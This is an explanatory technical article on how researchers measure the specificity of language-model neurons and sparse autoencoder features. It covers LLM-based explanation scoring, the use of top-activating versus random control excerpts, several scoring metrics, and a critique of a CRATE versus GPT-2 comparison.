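# Measuring neuron specificity in language models with top-activating and random text excerpts

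## What neuron specificity means and how excerpts are used to measure it

Neuron specificity is the degree to which a single unit in a language model responds to only one kind of text. Researchers who study how these models work care about it because a specific neuron is easy to interpret. If a neuron is active only on the days of the week, an observer can tell from its activity that the text has mentioned one. Researchers can't check a neuron against all text, so they collect short excerpts on which it is strongly active, add random ones for comparison, and leave most of the judging to other language models.

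### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron is one hidden unit in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. It has one value at each token, called its activation. In the simplest convention, a neuron fires at a token if its activation there is above zero, and it fires on an excerpt if it fires at any token in the excerpt.

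Few neurons are as specific as the weekday example. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, the requests browsers send to web servers, and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A calculation in the same paper shows why training can produce them. It uses a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the model predicts better with the less specific neuron.

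Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to get cleaner units than neurons. An SAE is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few active units out of many. The units are called features, and the main run turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Like a neuron, a feature has one activation per token, so researchers score both the same way, and what follows applies to both.

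### Explain, simulate, score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) set the pattern for automated scoring at OpenAI with a three-step procedure.

1. **Explain.** The researchers run the model under study over a large body of text and record the neuron's activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, put the search at 50,000 texts, of which the 20 with the highest activations supply the material for the explanation. A second model, the explainer, reads top-activating excerpts with their activations and writes a short description of what the neuron fires on.
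2. **Simulate.** A third model, the simulator, gets the description and some excerpts without the activations. It predicts the neuron's activation at every token, as a whole number from 0 to 10 according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and near 0 when they bear no relation to it.

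Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain and simulate neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The same loop can be applied to features with little change. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version with 64-token excerpts, in which GPT-4 writes the description from five of the 20 top-activating excerpts, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 predicts activations on five other strongly activating excerpts and five random ones.

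OpenAI ran the loop on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and found more than 1,000 with an explanation that scored at least 0.8. A low score is ambiguous because the loop scores a neuron and its description together. The explainer may have written a poor description of a specific neuron, or the neuron may respond to so many things that no short description would fit.

### Two meanings of specificity

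The terms sensitivity, specificity and precision come from the statistics of yes-or-no tests. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out, and precision is the share of its positive results that are correct. Calculating any of them requires a ground truth to compare the test results with, and for neurons there are two candidates.

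One way to define neuron specificity starts from a concept and treats the neuron as a test for it. Specificity is then the share of text without the concept on which the neuron does not activate. Similar measures are older than the explaining loop. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes *concept selectivity* as the neuron's average activation on sentences that contain the concept minus its average on sentences that do not. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do research on SAEs, also starts from the concept and measures how well a feature's activation ranks texts about the concept above control texts.

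An explanation can also be tested against the neuron's recorded activity. A language model, called the scorer, reads the explanation and an excerpt and predicts whether the neuron fires on that excerpt. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a good explanation should work as a classifier that separates activating text from the rest. Explanation specificity is the share of non-activating excerpts that the scorer correctly rejects.

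The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Take 1,000 random excerpts and an invented neuron whose explanation names a single concept.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Concept absent | 40 | 950 | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that the scorer recognises the concept without error, so it answers "yes" on exactly the ten excerpts in the top row. The same four counts then give two sets of rates.

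| | Concept as truth (rates the neuron) | Neuron as truth (rates the explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/48 = 0.17 |
| Specificity | 950/990 = 0.96 | 950/952 = 0.998 |
| Precision | 8/48 = 0.17 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

Both specificities look excellent, but five out of six of the neuron's firings are unrelated to the concept, so nobody looking at its activity would call it a detector of anything.

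With no off-concept firings, neuron specificity is 1.00 and explanation sensitivity is 8/8, also 1.00. With 80, neuron specificity drops to 0.92 and explanation sensitivity to 0.09. Explanation specificity is 0.998 in every case because it is calculated only from excerpts on which the neuron does not fire. Off-concept firings therefore lower the explanation's sensitivity, and a researcher can learn almost nothing from the explanation's specificity about whether the neuron is specific.

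A description that is too broad lowers explanation specificity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that GPT-4 explained as "days of the week". The neuron fires on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday", so the description is too broad. It also fires in a sentence about Philadelphia, which the description does not cover.

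Neither rate is enough alone. The description "any text" would have perfect explanation sensitivity, since the scorer would answer "yes" every time the neuron fired. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) demonstrates the problem by adding errors to correct concept labels and checking whether each measure gets worse. When the labels covered too much text, recall (another word for sensitivity) got worse in 0% of cases and precision in at least 98%. When some correct labels were missing, recall got worse in over 95% of cases and precision in fewer than half.

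Papers do not always use the table's names for these quantities, which makes them easy to confuse when comparing results. Bricken and colleagues call a feature specific if the context is usually present when the feature is on. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) use the word in the same way in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of SAEs trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. In the table, this quantity is 8/48, which is the neuron's precision in statistical terms. Huang and colleagues treat the neuron's firings as the ground truth, so they call the same 8/48 recall. They tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 with GPT-4 and found a mean recall of 0.50 and a mean precision of 0.64. Because they built their test sentences to expose errors, these figures are not rates for ordinary text. Still, even for these high-scoring explanations, about half of the firings they tested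 fell outside the description.

When a concept is rare, there is good reason to prefer the share of firings that are on the concept (8/48) to neuron specificity (950/990), because nearly every unit that seldom fires has a high neuron specificity. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Even if the feature fired on every Arabic token, it would be active on no more than 0.16% of all tokens (0.13 divided by 0.81), and no more than about 0.03% of all tokens would be off-concept firings. Its neuron specificity is therefore above 0.999. If only a quarter of its firings were on Arabic, its neuron specificity would still be above 0.99. For rare concepts, neuron specificity should therefore be reported together with the share of firings on the concept.

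The two excerpts in the table where the concept was present but the neuron did not fire reflect the neuron's sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that activating examples show what a feature does but not what it fails to do. They had a language model write new texts similar to each feature's activating examples. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, so a feature can be highly specific and still miss much of its concept.

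### Why top-activating excerpts need controls

The table counts firings but ignores their strength. Suppose the eight on-concept firings have activations of about 10 and the 40 off-concept firings have activations of about 1. A researcher who takes the eight strongest excerpts gets eight examples of the concept and none of the off-concept firings. The explainer describes the concept correctly, the scorer answers "yes" eight times, and the explanation's sensitivity on this sample is 1.00 instead of 0.17. Explanation specificity cannot be computed because the sample has no excerpt on which the neuron is silent, so the explanation "any text" would score as well as the correct one. A simulator that predicts activations token by token is tested on some silent tokens inside these excerpts, but only ones close to the concept.

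Real features are less specific when they activate weakly. When the Arabic feature's activation is above 5, 98% of its firings are on Arabic text, compared with only 25% when it is barely active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, concludes from the same ratings that the median text on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge. Paulo and colleagues find that explanations written from top examples tend to be concise and to describe those examples accurately, but to miss the rest of what activates the feature.

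Templeton and colleagues are not too worried about weak firings, since the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. Weighting by strength raises the concept's share in the example above from 0.17 of the firings to 0.67 of the total activation (80 of 120 units). Templeton and colleagues also observed that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. According to one reply to the LessWrong post, however, removing small activations still makes the model somewhat less accurate, and other computations may be using them. It seems right to count weak firings by default, and to state the threshold whenever a study leaves them out.

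To address this, researchers add control excerpts, usually random text, that they do not select for high activation. These give the scorer text it should reject, and they may catch the neuron firing outside its concept. Using only random excerpts would avoid bias, but most neurons fire too rarely for that to be practical. Five random excerpts from the table have a 78% chance of containing no firing, and the correlation is undefined when activations never vary. Bills and colleagues therefore use five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Paulo and colleagues describe oversampling top excerpts as a bias that researchers accept in exchange for a steadier score at low cost.

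However, five controls have only an 18.5% chance of including even one of the 40 off-concept firings; 50 controls would have about an 88% chance. Descriptions that are too broad are even harder to detect. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong, but the error shows only if a control contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, five random controls will include it about 0.5% of the time, and otherwise the explanation can get a perfect score. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools for this kind of scoring, likewise calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. More random text helps mainly with off-concept firing. Testing whether a description is too broad requires excerpts that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, and the table has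 two of those in 1,000.

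## Computing a score from activating and control excerpts

The procedure that Bills and colleagues developed at OpenAI scores a neuron's description with a single correlation. The score depends on how the researchers divide the excerpts between explaining and scoring, and on how they convert the simulator's output into predictions. Later researchers replaced the correlation with yes-or-no questions, which require less compute and measure something slightly different.

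### Dividing the excerpts

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) describes OpenAI's corpus as 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data, which gives 3.84 million activations per neuron. The excerpts are then ranked by their highest single activation. The figure of 50,000 texts mentioned earlier comes from Atkinson and Feucht.

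*autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an Alignment Forum post that applies the procedure to SAE features, instead ranks excerpts by average activation. This favours excerpts that keep a neuron weakly active over those with one strong activation. For example, an excerpt with one activation of 10 and 63 zeros averages only 0.16, so it would rank below an excerpt on which the neuron stays at 0.2 throughout. The post also takes only one excerpt from each document. Excerpts from the same document may share a topic, which the explainer could mistake for the neuron's pattern.

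The top-and-random score usually uses five top-activating and five random excerpts, which total 640 tokens. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) also computes a random-only score from five random excerpts, which total 320 tokens.

The excerpts used for scoring should differ from those given to the explainer. Otherwise, a description that just lists the words in the explainer's five excerpts would score well without identifying any pattern. Bai and Ma's pseudocode passes the same excerpts to both the explainer and the simulator, so following it literally means testing the description on the text it came from.

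Bai and Ma's version of Anthropic's procedure tests the simulator on a larger set of 47 much shorter excerpts: ten top-activating, five random, two from each of 11 bands of activation strength, and ten fragments with most of their context removed. The bands ensure that weaker activations count toward the score, whereas OpenAI's selection includes them only by chance.

### Predicting an activation for every token

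OpenAI's explainer receives each excerpt as a list, with one token per line followed by its activation. The activations are whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's maximum in those excerpts. Lee and colleagues point out that this layout takes four times as many tokens as the text alone and is hard for people to read. Their simplest alternative shows the ordinary text and then lists the tokens with high activations, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

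The effect on the scores depended on the explainer. With GPT-3.5, the average score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the change from 0.121 to 0.124 was not significant. Typical scores were low with either explainer.

The simulator's prompt has the word "unknown" in place of each activation, along with worked examples for other neurons and a reminder that most activations will be 0. At each "unknown", the researchers average the whole numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator assigns to each, rather than having the simulator write out an answer. If the simulator puts 10% on 0, 70% on 1 and 20% on 2, the prediction for that token is 1.1. Predictions are usually not whole numbers, and a vague description tends to produce middling values because the simulator spreads its probability over several numbers.

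This method covers a whole excerpt in one pass, but it needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which many commercial providers don't offer. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as a simulator for this reason and used GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct instead. Using a separate prompt for every token avoids the need for prompt probabilities but is much slower.

### The correlation over pooled tokens

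To compute the score, the researchers put the tokens from all the scoring excerpts into one list. Write aᵢ for the neuron's true activation at token i, sᵢ for the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ for their averages over the whole list. The score is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

The numerator is large when the predictions and activations are above their respective averages at the same tokens. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number doesn't change r, so the researchers can compare predictions on the 0-to-10 scale directly with raw activations. For the same reason, a simulator whose predictions are all one-tenth of the correct values gets the same score as one that predicts the correct values.

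As an example, a toy neuron has activations [0, 0, 10, 0] and [0, 8, 0, 0] on two four-token top-activating excerpts, and [0, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 2, 0] on two random ones. If a narrow description leads the simulator to predict 10 on the tokens with activations 10 and 8, and 0 everywhere else, the actual and predicted activations both average 1.25 over the 16 tokens. The numerator is 155, the two sums in the denominator are 143 and 175, and r = 155/√(143 × 175) = 0.98.

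With a broader description, the simulator might also predict 10 on one token of the first random excerpt, where the neuron does not activate. The table adds two other cases for comparison.

| Tokens on which the simulator predicts 10 | Top-and-random | Random-only |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong tokens (narrow description) | 0.98 | undefined |
| Both strong tokens and one silent token (broad description) | 0.76 | −0.14 |
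| Only the strongest token | 0.76 | undefined |
| Both strong tokens and the weak one | 0.87 | 1.00 |

One false alarm and one missed strong firing lower the score by almost the same amount here, about 0.22 each. But Bai and Ma warn that top-and-random scoring penalises predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high. This is probably because half of the excerpts contain strong firings that a prediction can miss, while the few controls rarely contain the extra text that a broad description covers.

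A real feature from the Alignment Forum post shows a miss of this kind. GPT-4 described it as responding to the dollar sign, and the description scored 0.38. In one of the feature's top excerpts, the activation was 5.5 on a pound sign, 3.7 on a euro sign, 4.9 on a dollar sign and 0 on the 11 tokens around them. On these 14 tokens alone, predicting 10 for the dollar sign and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.55, while predicting 10 for all three currency signs and 0 elsewhere gives 0.98.

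In the last row of the toy table, the simulator identifies every token on which the neuron fires and makes no false alarms, yet the score is lower than for the narrow description, which misses the weak firing. This is because the correlation depends on strength as well as timing, and a prediction of 10 is further from the true value of 2 than a prediction of 0 is. The description in the last row is better for someone who wants to know whether the neuron ever fires outside its concept, so a high top-and-random score is poor evidence about weak firings.

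A correlation computed only on random excerpts can be undefined. The narrow description makes only one small error on the eight random tokens, but it predicts 0 for all of them, so s doesn't vary and the correlation's denominator is zero. A measure based on absolute error, such as 1 − Σ|aᵢ − sᵢ|/Σ|aᵢ|, avoids this. On the random excerpts, it gives 0 for the narrow description and −5 for the broad one. However, it requires predictions in the neuron's own units, and it is also undefined if the neuron's activation is zero on every token.

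To deal with silent excerpts, the Alignment Forum post uses only random excerpts on which the activation varies. This makes an undefined score less likely, but it removes much of the text on which a broad description should fail. For the invented neuron in the previous section, which fires on 48 of 1,000 random excerpts, the rule would exclude the other 952.

The pooled correlation includes differences between excerpts, so it is not the average of the correlations within each excerpt. For example, a unit's activation might alternate between 8 and 10 throughout the top-activating excerpts and between 0 and 2 throughout the random ones. A simulator that predicts 10 for every token of the top-activating excerpts and 0 for every token of the random ones would score 0.97 by distinguishing the two groups, even though its predictions contain no information about which tokens within an excerpt have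 the higher activations.

The post reports this pattern in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The units were coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Some of these coordinates stay high through an entire excerpt, and GPT-4 described a few of them with phrases such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists". Those descriptions were enough to separate pages of numbers from other text. SAE features scored higher than the coordinates when top-activating and random excerpts were scored separately, but not when their tokens were pooled. Reporting the top-only and random-only correlations next to the pooled one would reveal such cases and would require no new predictions.

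Bills and colleagues had a more direct test, which was to replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the model's output changed. According to Atkinson and Feucht, this took too much compute for routine use, and the correlation turned out to be a reasonable substitute. Bills and colleagues also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

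### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting exact strengths is mostly unnecessary for SAE features. A feature is at zero on almost all tokens, so a predictor could account for most of the variation by giving the feature's average non-zero activation where it predicts a firing and zero elsewhere. This also holds for the toy neuron, where predicting the same value on all three firings gives a correlation of 0.87, which means the on-off pattern explains 0.76 (0.87 squared) of the variance. If whether a feature fires matters more than how strongly, a yes-or-no question can test an explanation with less compute.

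In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five excerpts in random order, then returns a 1 or a 0 for each. One example in the prompt uses an explanation about American football positions, especially the tight end. The correct answer is 1 for a sentence about the Patriots' tight end and 0 for a phrase about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The scorer does not have to identify which token activates the feature.

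Because each answer is short, researchers can use more excerpts and a wider range of activation strengths. EleutherAI describes a version with five activating excerpts drawn from deciles of the activation distribution and twenty random non-activating ones. In their comparison of explanation methods, Paulo and colleagues used 100 non-activating excerpts for each feature and 100 activating ones, ten from each decile, so weak firings counted as much as strong ones, unlike in the top-and-random score.

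Fuzzing marks certain tokens in an excerpt. The scorer classifies the marks as correct or incorrect, and an excerpt passes only if every marked token fits the explanation. In a correct example, the marks surround the tokens on which the feature fires. This brings the test closer to simulation, provided that the marks do not reveal the answer.

Across 800 explanations scored by Paulo and colleagues, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. One feature helps explain the gap. It fires on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed because", and its explanation was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", used in a formal or descriptive tone. The fuzzing score was 0.9 because the scorer could see that the marked word was a linking verb. The detection score was 0.43 because almost any sentence could fit the explanation. A high fuzzing score with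 a low detection score suggests that the explanation identifies the right tokens but gives too little detail about their context.

Simulation can also give much lower scores than fuzzing. Another feature's explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A fuzzing scorer only has to identify whether the marked text belongs to a web address, whereas a simulator must predict which parts of the address activate the feature, which the explanation didn't specify.

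The price difference is large. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring with 100 excerpts per feature. Token counts are for one feature, and prices are for 100,000 features.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost with Llama 70b | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, one pass per excerpt | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
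| Simulation, one prompt per token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Detection costs about a sixth as much as one-pass simulation with the same model. The gap is wider for closed models that don't provide prompt probabilities, because they only allow token-by-token simulation. In practice, researchers save money on simulation by using fewer excerpts, so detection's main advantage may be that it allows many more control excerpts for the same budget.

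### Turning yes-or-no answers into a score

Suppose a scorer accepts nine of ten top-activating excerpts and rejects 14 of 15 random ones on which the neuron does not activate. The explanation's sensitivity is 9/10 = 0.90 and its specificity is 14/15 = 0.93. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is about 0.92. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is also 0.92 here (23/25).

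Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ widely when one group of excerpts is much larger than the other. With ten activating excerpts and 990 silent ones, a scorer that always answers "no" has a plain accuracy of 0.99 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Using equal numbers of both kinds, as Paulo and colleagues did, makes the two measures identical. Even then, a single average can hide a large difference between sensitivity and specificity.

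With only fifteen controls, a measured specificity of 0.93 is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.68 to nearly 1. Even if it is exactly 14/15, the scorer wrongly accepts one in 15 excerpts that don't activate the feature, which is a high error rate when activating excerpts are rare. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the corpus. If one excerpt in 1,000 activates the feature and the scorer accepts 90% of those, only about 1.3% of the excerpts it accepts in ordinary text will activate the feature. In the test set the figure is 90%, because ten of its 25 excerpts activate the feature.

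When a scorer produces a rating instead of a yes or no, researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating excerpt gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen control, counting ties as half. If three activating excerpts get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three controls get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the activating excerpt has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Ratings unrelated to whether an excerpt is activating or a control would give 0.5 on average.

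Paulo and colleagues use the AUROC for two further scores. For the surprisal score, a language model computes the probability of an excerpt twice, once with the explanation as context and once with the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise the probability of activating excerpts more than that of controls. For the embedding score, a small model turns the explanation and the excerpt into vectors, and the excerpt's rating is the similarity between the two. The embedding score costs only about $50 per 100,000 features.

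Embedding scoring takes little compute, but it can give a low score to an explanation that predicts activations well. One feature fires on "plus" in sentences about anything from installation costs to Wonder Woman. A simulator given an explanation about conjunctions and added information predicted the feature's activations with a score of 0.73, but the embedding score was only 0.43 because the sentences have no topic in common with the explanation. Across 81 explanations that people had rated, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.32 for embedding, 0.34 for surprisal, 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues recommend embedding for quick comparisons and for separating clearly bad explanations from good ones.

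Balanced accuracy and AUROC do little to penalize overly broad explanations of rare features. Suppose a neuron fires on ten of 10,000 excerpts, and an explanation covers those ten and ten others. The neuron doesn't fire on half of the excerpts the explanation covers, but the explanation's specificity is 9,980/9,990 and its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.67. Its intersection over union (IoU), the number of excerpts that are both covered and activating divided by the number that are either, is 0.50. The Pearson correlation between whether the explanation covers an excerpt and whether the neuron fires on it is 0.71.

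This fits the results of *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, where only five of 18 measures passed both label tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy and the AUROC are not among them. But a better formula can't make up for missing controls. In the example, 100 random controls have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten excerpts that the explanation wrongly covers.

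### Purity

Detection and fuzzing take the neuron's activity as the truth and rate the explanation. Puri and colleagues (2025) do the reverse with purity, a measure in *FADE*, their framework for evaluating feature descriptions. They take a language model's judgments of which excerpts contain the described concept as the truth and rate the neuron's activations. They score the activations by average precision, ranking the excerpts from highest to lowest activation. For each excerpt that contains the concept, they find the share of excerpts at or above that rank that contain it, and they average these shares.

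If only three excerpts contain the concept, and they rank first, second and fourth by activation, the shares of concept excerpts up to each of those ranks are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The average precision is the mean of these shares, 0.92. It would be 1 if the three concept excerpts had the three highest activations.

The invented neuron from the previous section fires on eight excerpts with the concept and 40 without it, and does not fire on two others that contain it. If the eight on-concept firings are the strongest, the average precision is about 0.80. If they are the weakest, it is about 0.08. In both cases, the share of firings on the concept is 8/48 = 0.17 and neuron specificity is 0.96. Purity therefore reflects whether the concept dominates the neuron's strong activations, which the other two measures do not.

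In the favourable case, the 40 off-concept firings barely lower the purity because they rank below the eight relevant ones. A high purity therefore doesn't show that the neuron responds only to the concept.

Computing purity also requires judging whether each excerpt contains the concept, including excerpts on which the neuron does not activate. If a concept occurs in one excerpt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 excerpts has about a 90% chance of containing no examples, and average precision is then undefined. Adding top-activating excerpts supplies examples of the concept but changes the mix of text being ranked, so purity values from samples with different mixes are not directly comparable.

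## Choosing the control excerpts

A test can reveal an error in an explanation only if it includes excerpts for which the explanation predicts the wrong activation. EleutherAI illustrates this with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

To see which excerpts reveal which mistake, suppose a corpus of 100,000 excerpts contains 60 with "don't stop", on which the feature fires strongly, and 40 with "won't stop", on which it fires weakly. Another 400 contain "stop" in other phrases, and the feature does not fire on those or on the rest of the corpus. The table shows the share of excerpts a scorer would classify correctly if it applied each explanation without error.

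| Explanation | Strongest excerpts | Activating excerpts of all strengths | Random silent excerpts | Silent excerpts with "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Stop" (too broad) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.00 |
| "Stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All four explanations get a perfect score on the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. Random control excerpts show that "any text" is wrong, but they hardly affect the score of the broad explanation, which fails only on excerpts that contain "stop" and don't activate the neuron. The narrow explanation fails only when the test includes excerpts that activate the neuron more weakly.

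### No controls

The simplest test has no controls. Raters look at the excerpts that activate the neuron most, and the score is the share that fit the explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that this is the same as measuring recall, so the score does not fall when the explanation also fits excerpts that don't activate the neuron, however many there are.

The paper's example is a neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has a recall of 1 because it covers all three pets, but its precision is 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Of the four labels tried, only "pet" scores 1 on both. "Pet" also has the highest intersection over union, at 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

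The paper's two label tests generalise this example. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, and the extra-labels test adds positive labels. A measure without controls passes the missing-labels test but fails the extra-labels test. The paper treats passing both as a minimum requirement, so a measure that passes may still have other faults.

Top-and-random sampling is also among the methods the paper lists as failing. It probably has more trouble with the extra-labels test, which adds labels to excerpts that don't activate the neuron. When a concept is rare, a few random controls will almost never include one of those excerpts.

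Studies of image models have the same problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that most studies show paid raters only the images that activate a neuron most. They repeat the criticism in *Beyond Top Activations*, the version for the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026. Studies designed this way leave out the neuron's weaker firings and the images that fit the explanation without activating the neuron. They therefore measure recall only for the strongest firings. In the table above, the narrow explanation has a recall of 1.00 on those and 0.60 on all firings.

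### Random excerpts

Random controls are good at exposing explanations that fit a large share of ordinary text, such as "nouns" or "formal writing", but much worse at exposing ones that are only somewhat too broad. To have a 95% chance of including at least one excerpt that the explanation wrongly covers, a researcher needs about 3/p controls, where p is the share of such excerpts in the corpus. The explanation "the word 'stop'" wrongly covers 0.4% of the corpus, so testing it takes about 750 controls. Even then, a single error among 750 would hardly change the score.

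EleutherAI adds that simulation is also biased towards recall, since a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation. It expects this bias to get worse as SAEs grow, because the features become rarer and more specific.

For example, the explanation for one neuron that Bai and Ma print in full refers to the regulation of mRNA expression, carbohydrate metabolism, colorectal cancer cells and gene signalling, and it scored 0.44. Every top excerpt they print contains "expression", "overexpression" or "overexpressed", so the neuron may respond to something much narrower than the explanation describes. The random excerpts printed beside them are about a Moravian missionary in Antigua and fellowships in science policy, so they can't show whether the neuron also fires on cancer research without references to gene expression.

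Random text is better for detecting when a neuron fires outside the concept, and Bai and Ma rely on this when they use random-only scores as evidence of specificity.

### CRATE and GPT-2

CRATE is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with a step in each layer that pushes its activations towards sparsity. Bai and Ma trained CRATE and GPT-2 models with the same numbers of layers on the same corpus and scored their neurons in both ways. The scores in the table are correlations multiplied by 100, so 6.8 means a correlation of 0.068.

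| Layers | Top-and-random: CRATE | Top-and-random: GPT-2 | Random-only: CRATE | Random-only: GPT-2 | CRATE's relative lead, random-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | −46% |
| 2 | 8.05 | 4.2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 256% |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.57 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 515% |
| 6 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 103% |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.34 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 92% |

At 12 layers, CRATE leads by 0.46 points on the top-and-random score and by 2.45 on the random-only score. The gap is also wider on the random-only score at two, three and six layers. Bai and Ma conclude that CRATE is more specific, meaning that its neurons are better at not firing on irrelevant tokens.

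All of these correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.068 means the predictions account for less than 0.5% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the neurons do remains unexplained in both models.

The paper's headline figure is a relative improvement of "up to 103%", which is the random-only result at six layers. By the same calculation, the improvement is 256% at two layers and 515% at three. These percentages are large mainly because GPT-2's scores are close to zero. For example, one layer in the three-layer GPT-2 has an average random-only score of −0.3. Differences in points are easier to interpret, and the largest random-only lead is about 7 points, or 0.07 in correlation.

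Bai and Ma also report a variance for each score, but it measures how much the averages differ between layers, not how much scores vary between neurons or would change if the models were trained again. Treating the layers as independent measurements gives CRATE's 12-layer lead a standard error of roughly 1.4 points on the top-and-random score and 1.0 on the random-only score. The first lead is well within its standard error, and the second is about 2.4 times its standard error. The six-layer lead in the headline result is 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.3. These standard errors may be too small because layers of one model are not really independent.

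The 12-layer lead on random text may well be real, but it doesn't measure specificity, because a random-only score gives no credit for staying inactive. The Arabic feature from *Towards Monosemanticity* would usually be inactive on five random excerpts, which would leave its random-only correlation undefined. A neuron that fires on commas would fire in nearly all of them and could get a high score.

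Bai and Ma leave out GPT-2 neurons that are silent on the random excerpts when they plot the distribution of scores, but they do not say how they handled these neurons when computing the averages in the table. This could greatly affect how the averages should be read. If half of the 12-layer GPT-2's neurons were silent and counted as zero, the other half would average 5.34, slightly above CRATE's 5.12. If the averages exclude silent neurons, they omit some of the neurons most likely to be specific.

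The CRATE neurons that Bai and Ma score also fire more often than GPT-2's, which they attribute to measuring the two models at different points in the computation. More firings on random text give the simulator more to predict, so part of CRATE's lead could come from neurons that respond to common things. A fair comparison would use neurons from the two models that fire about equally often.

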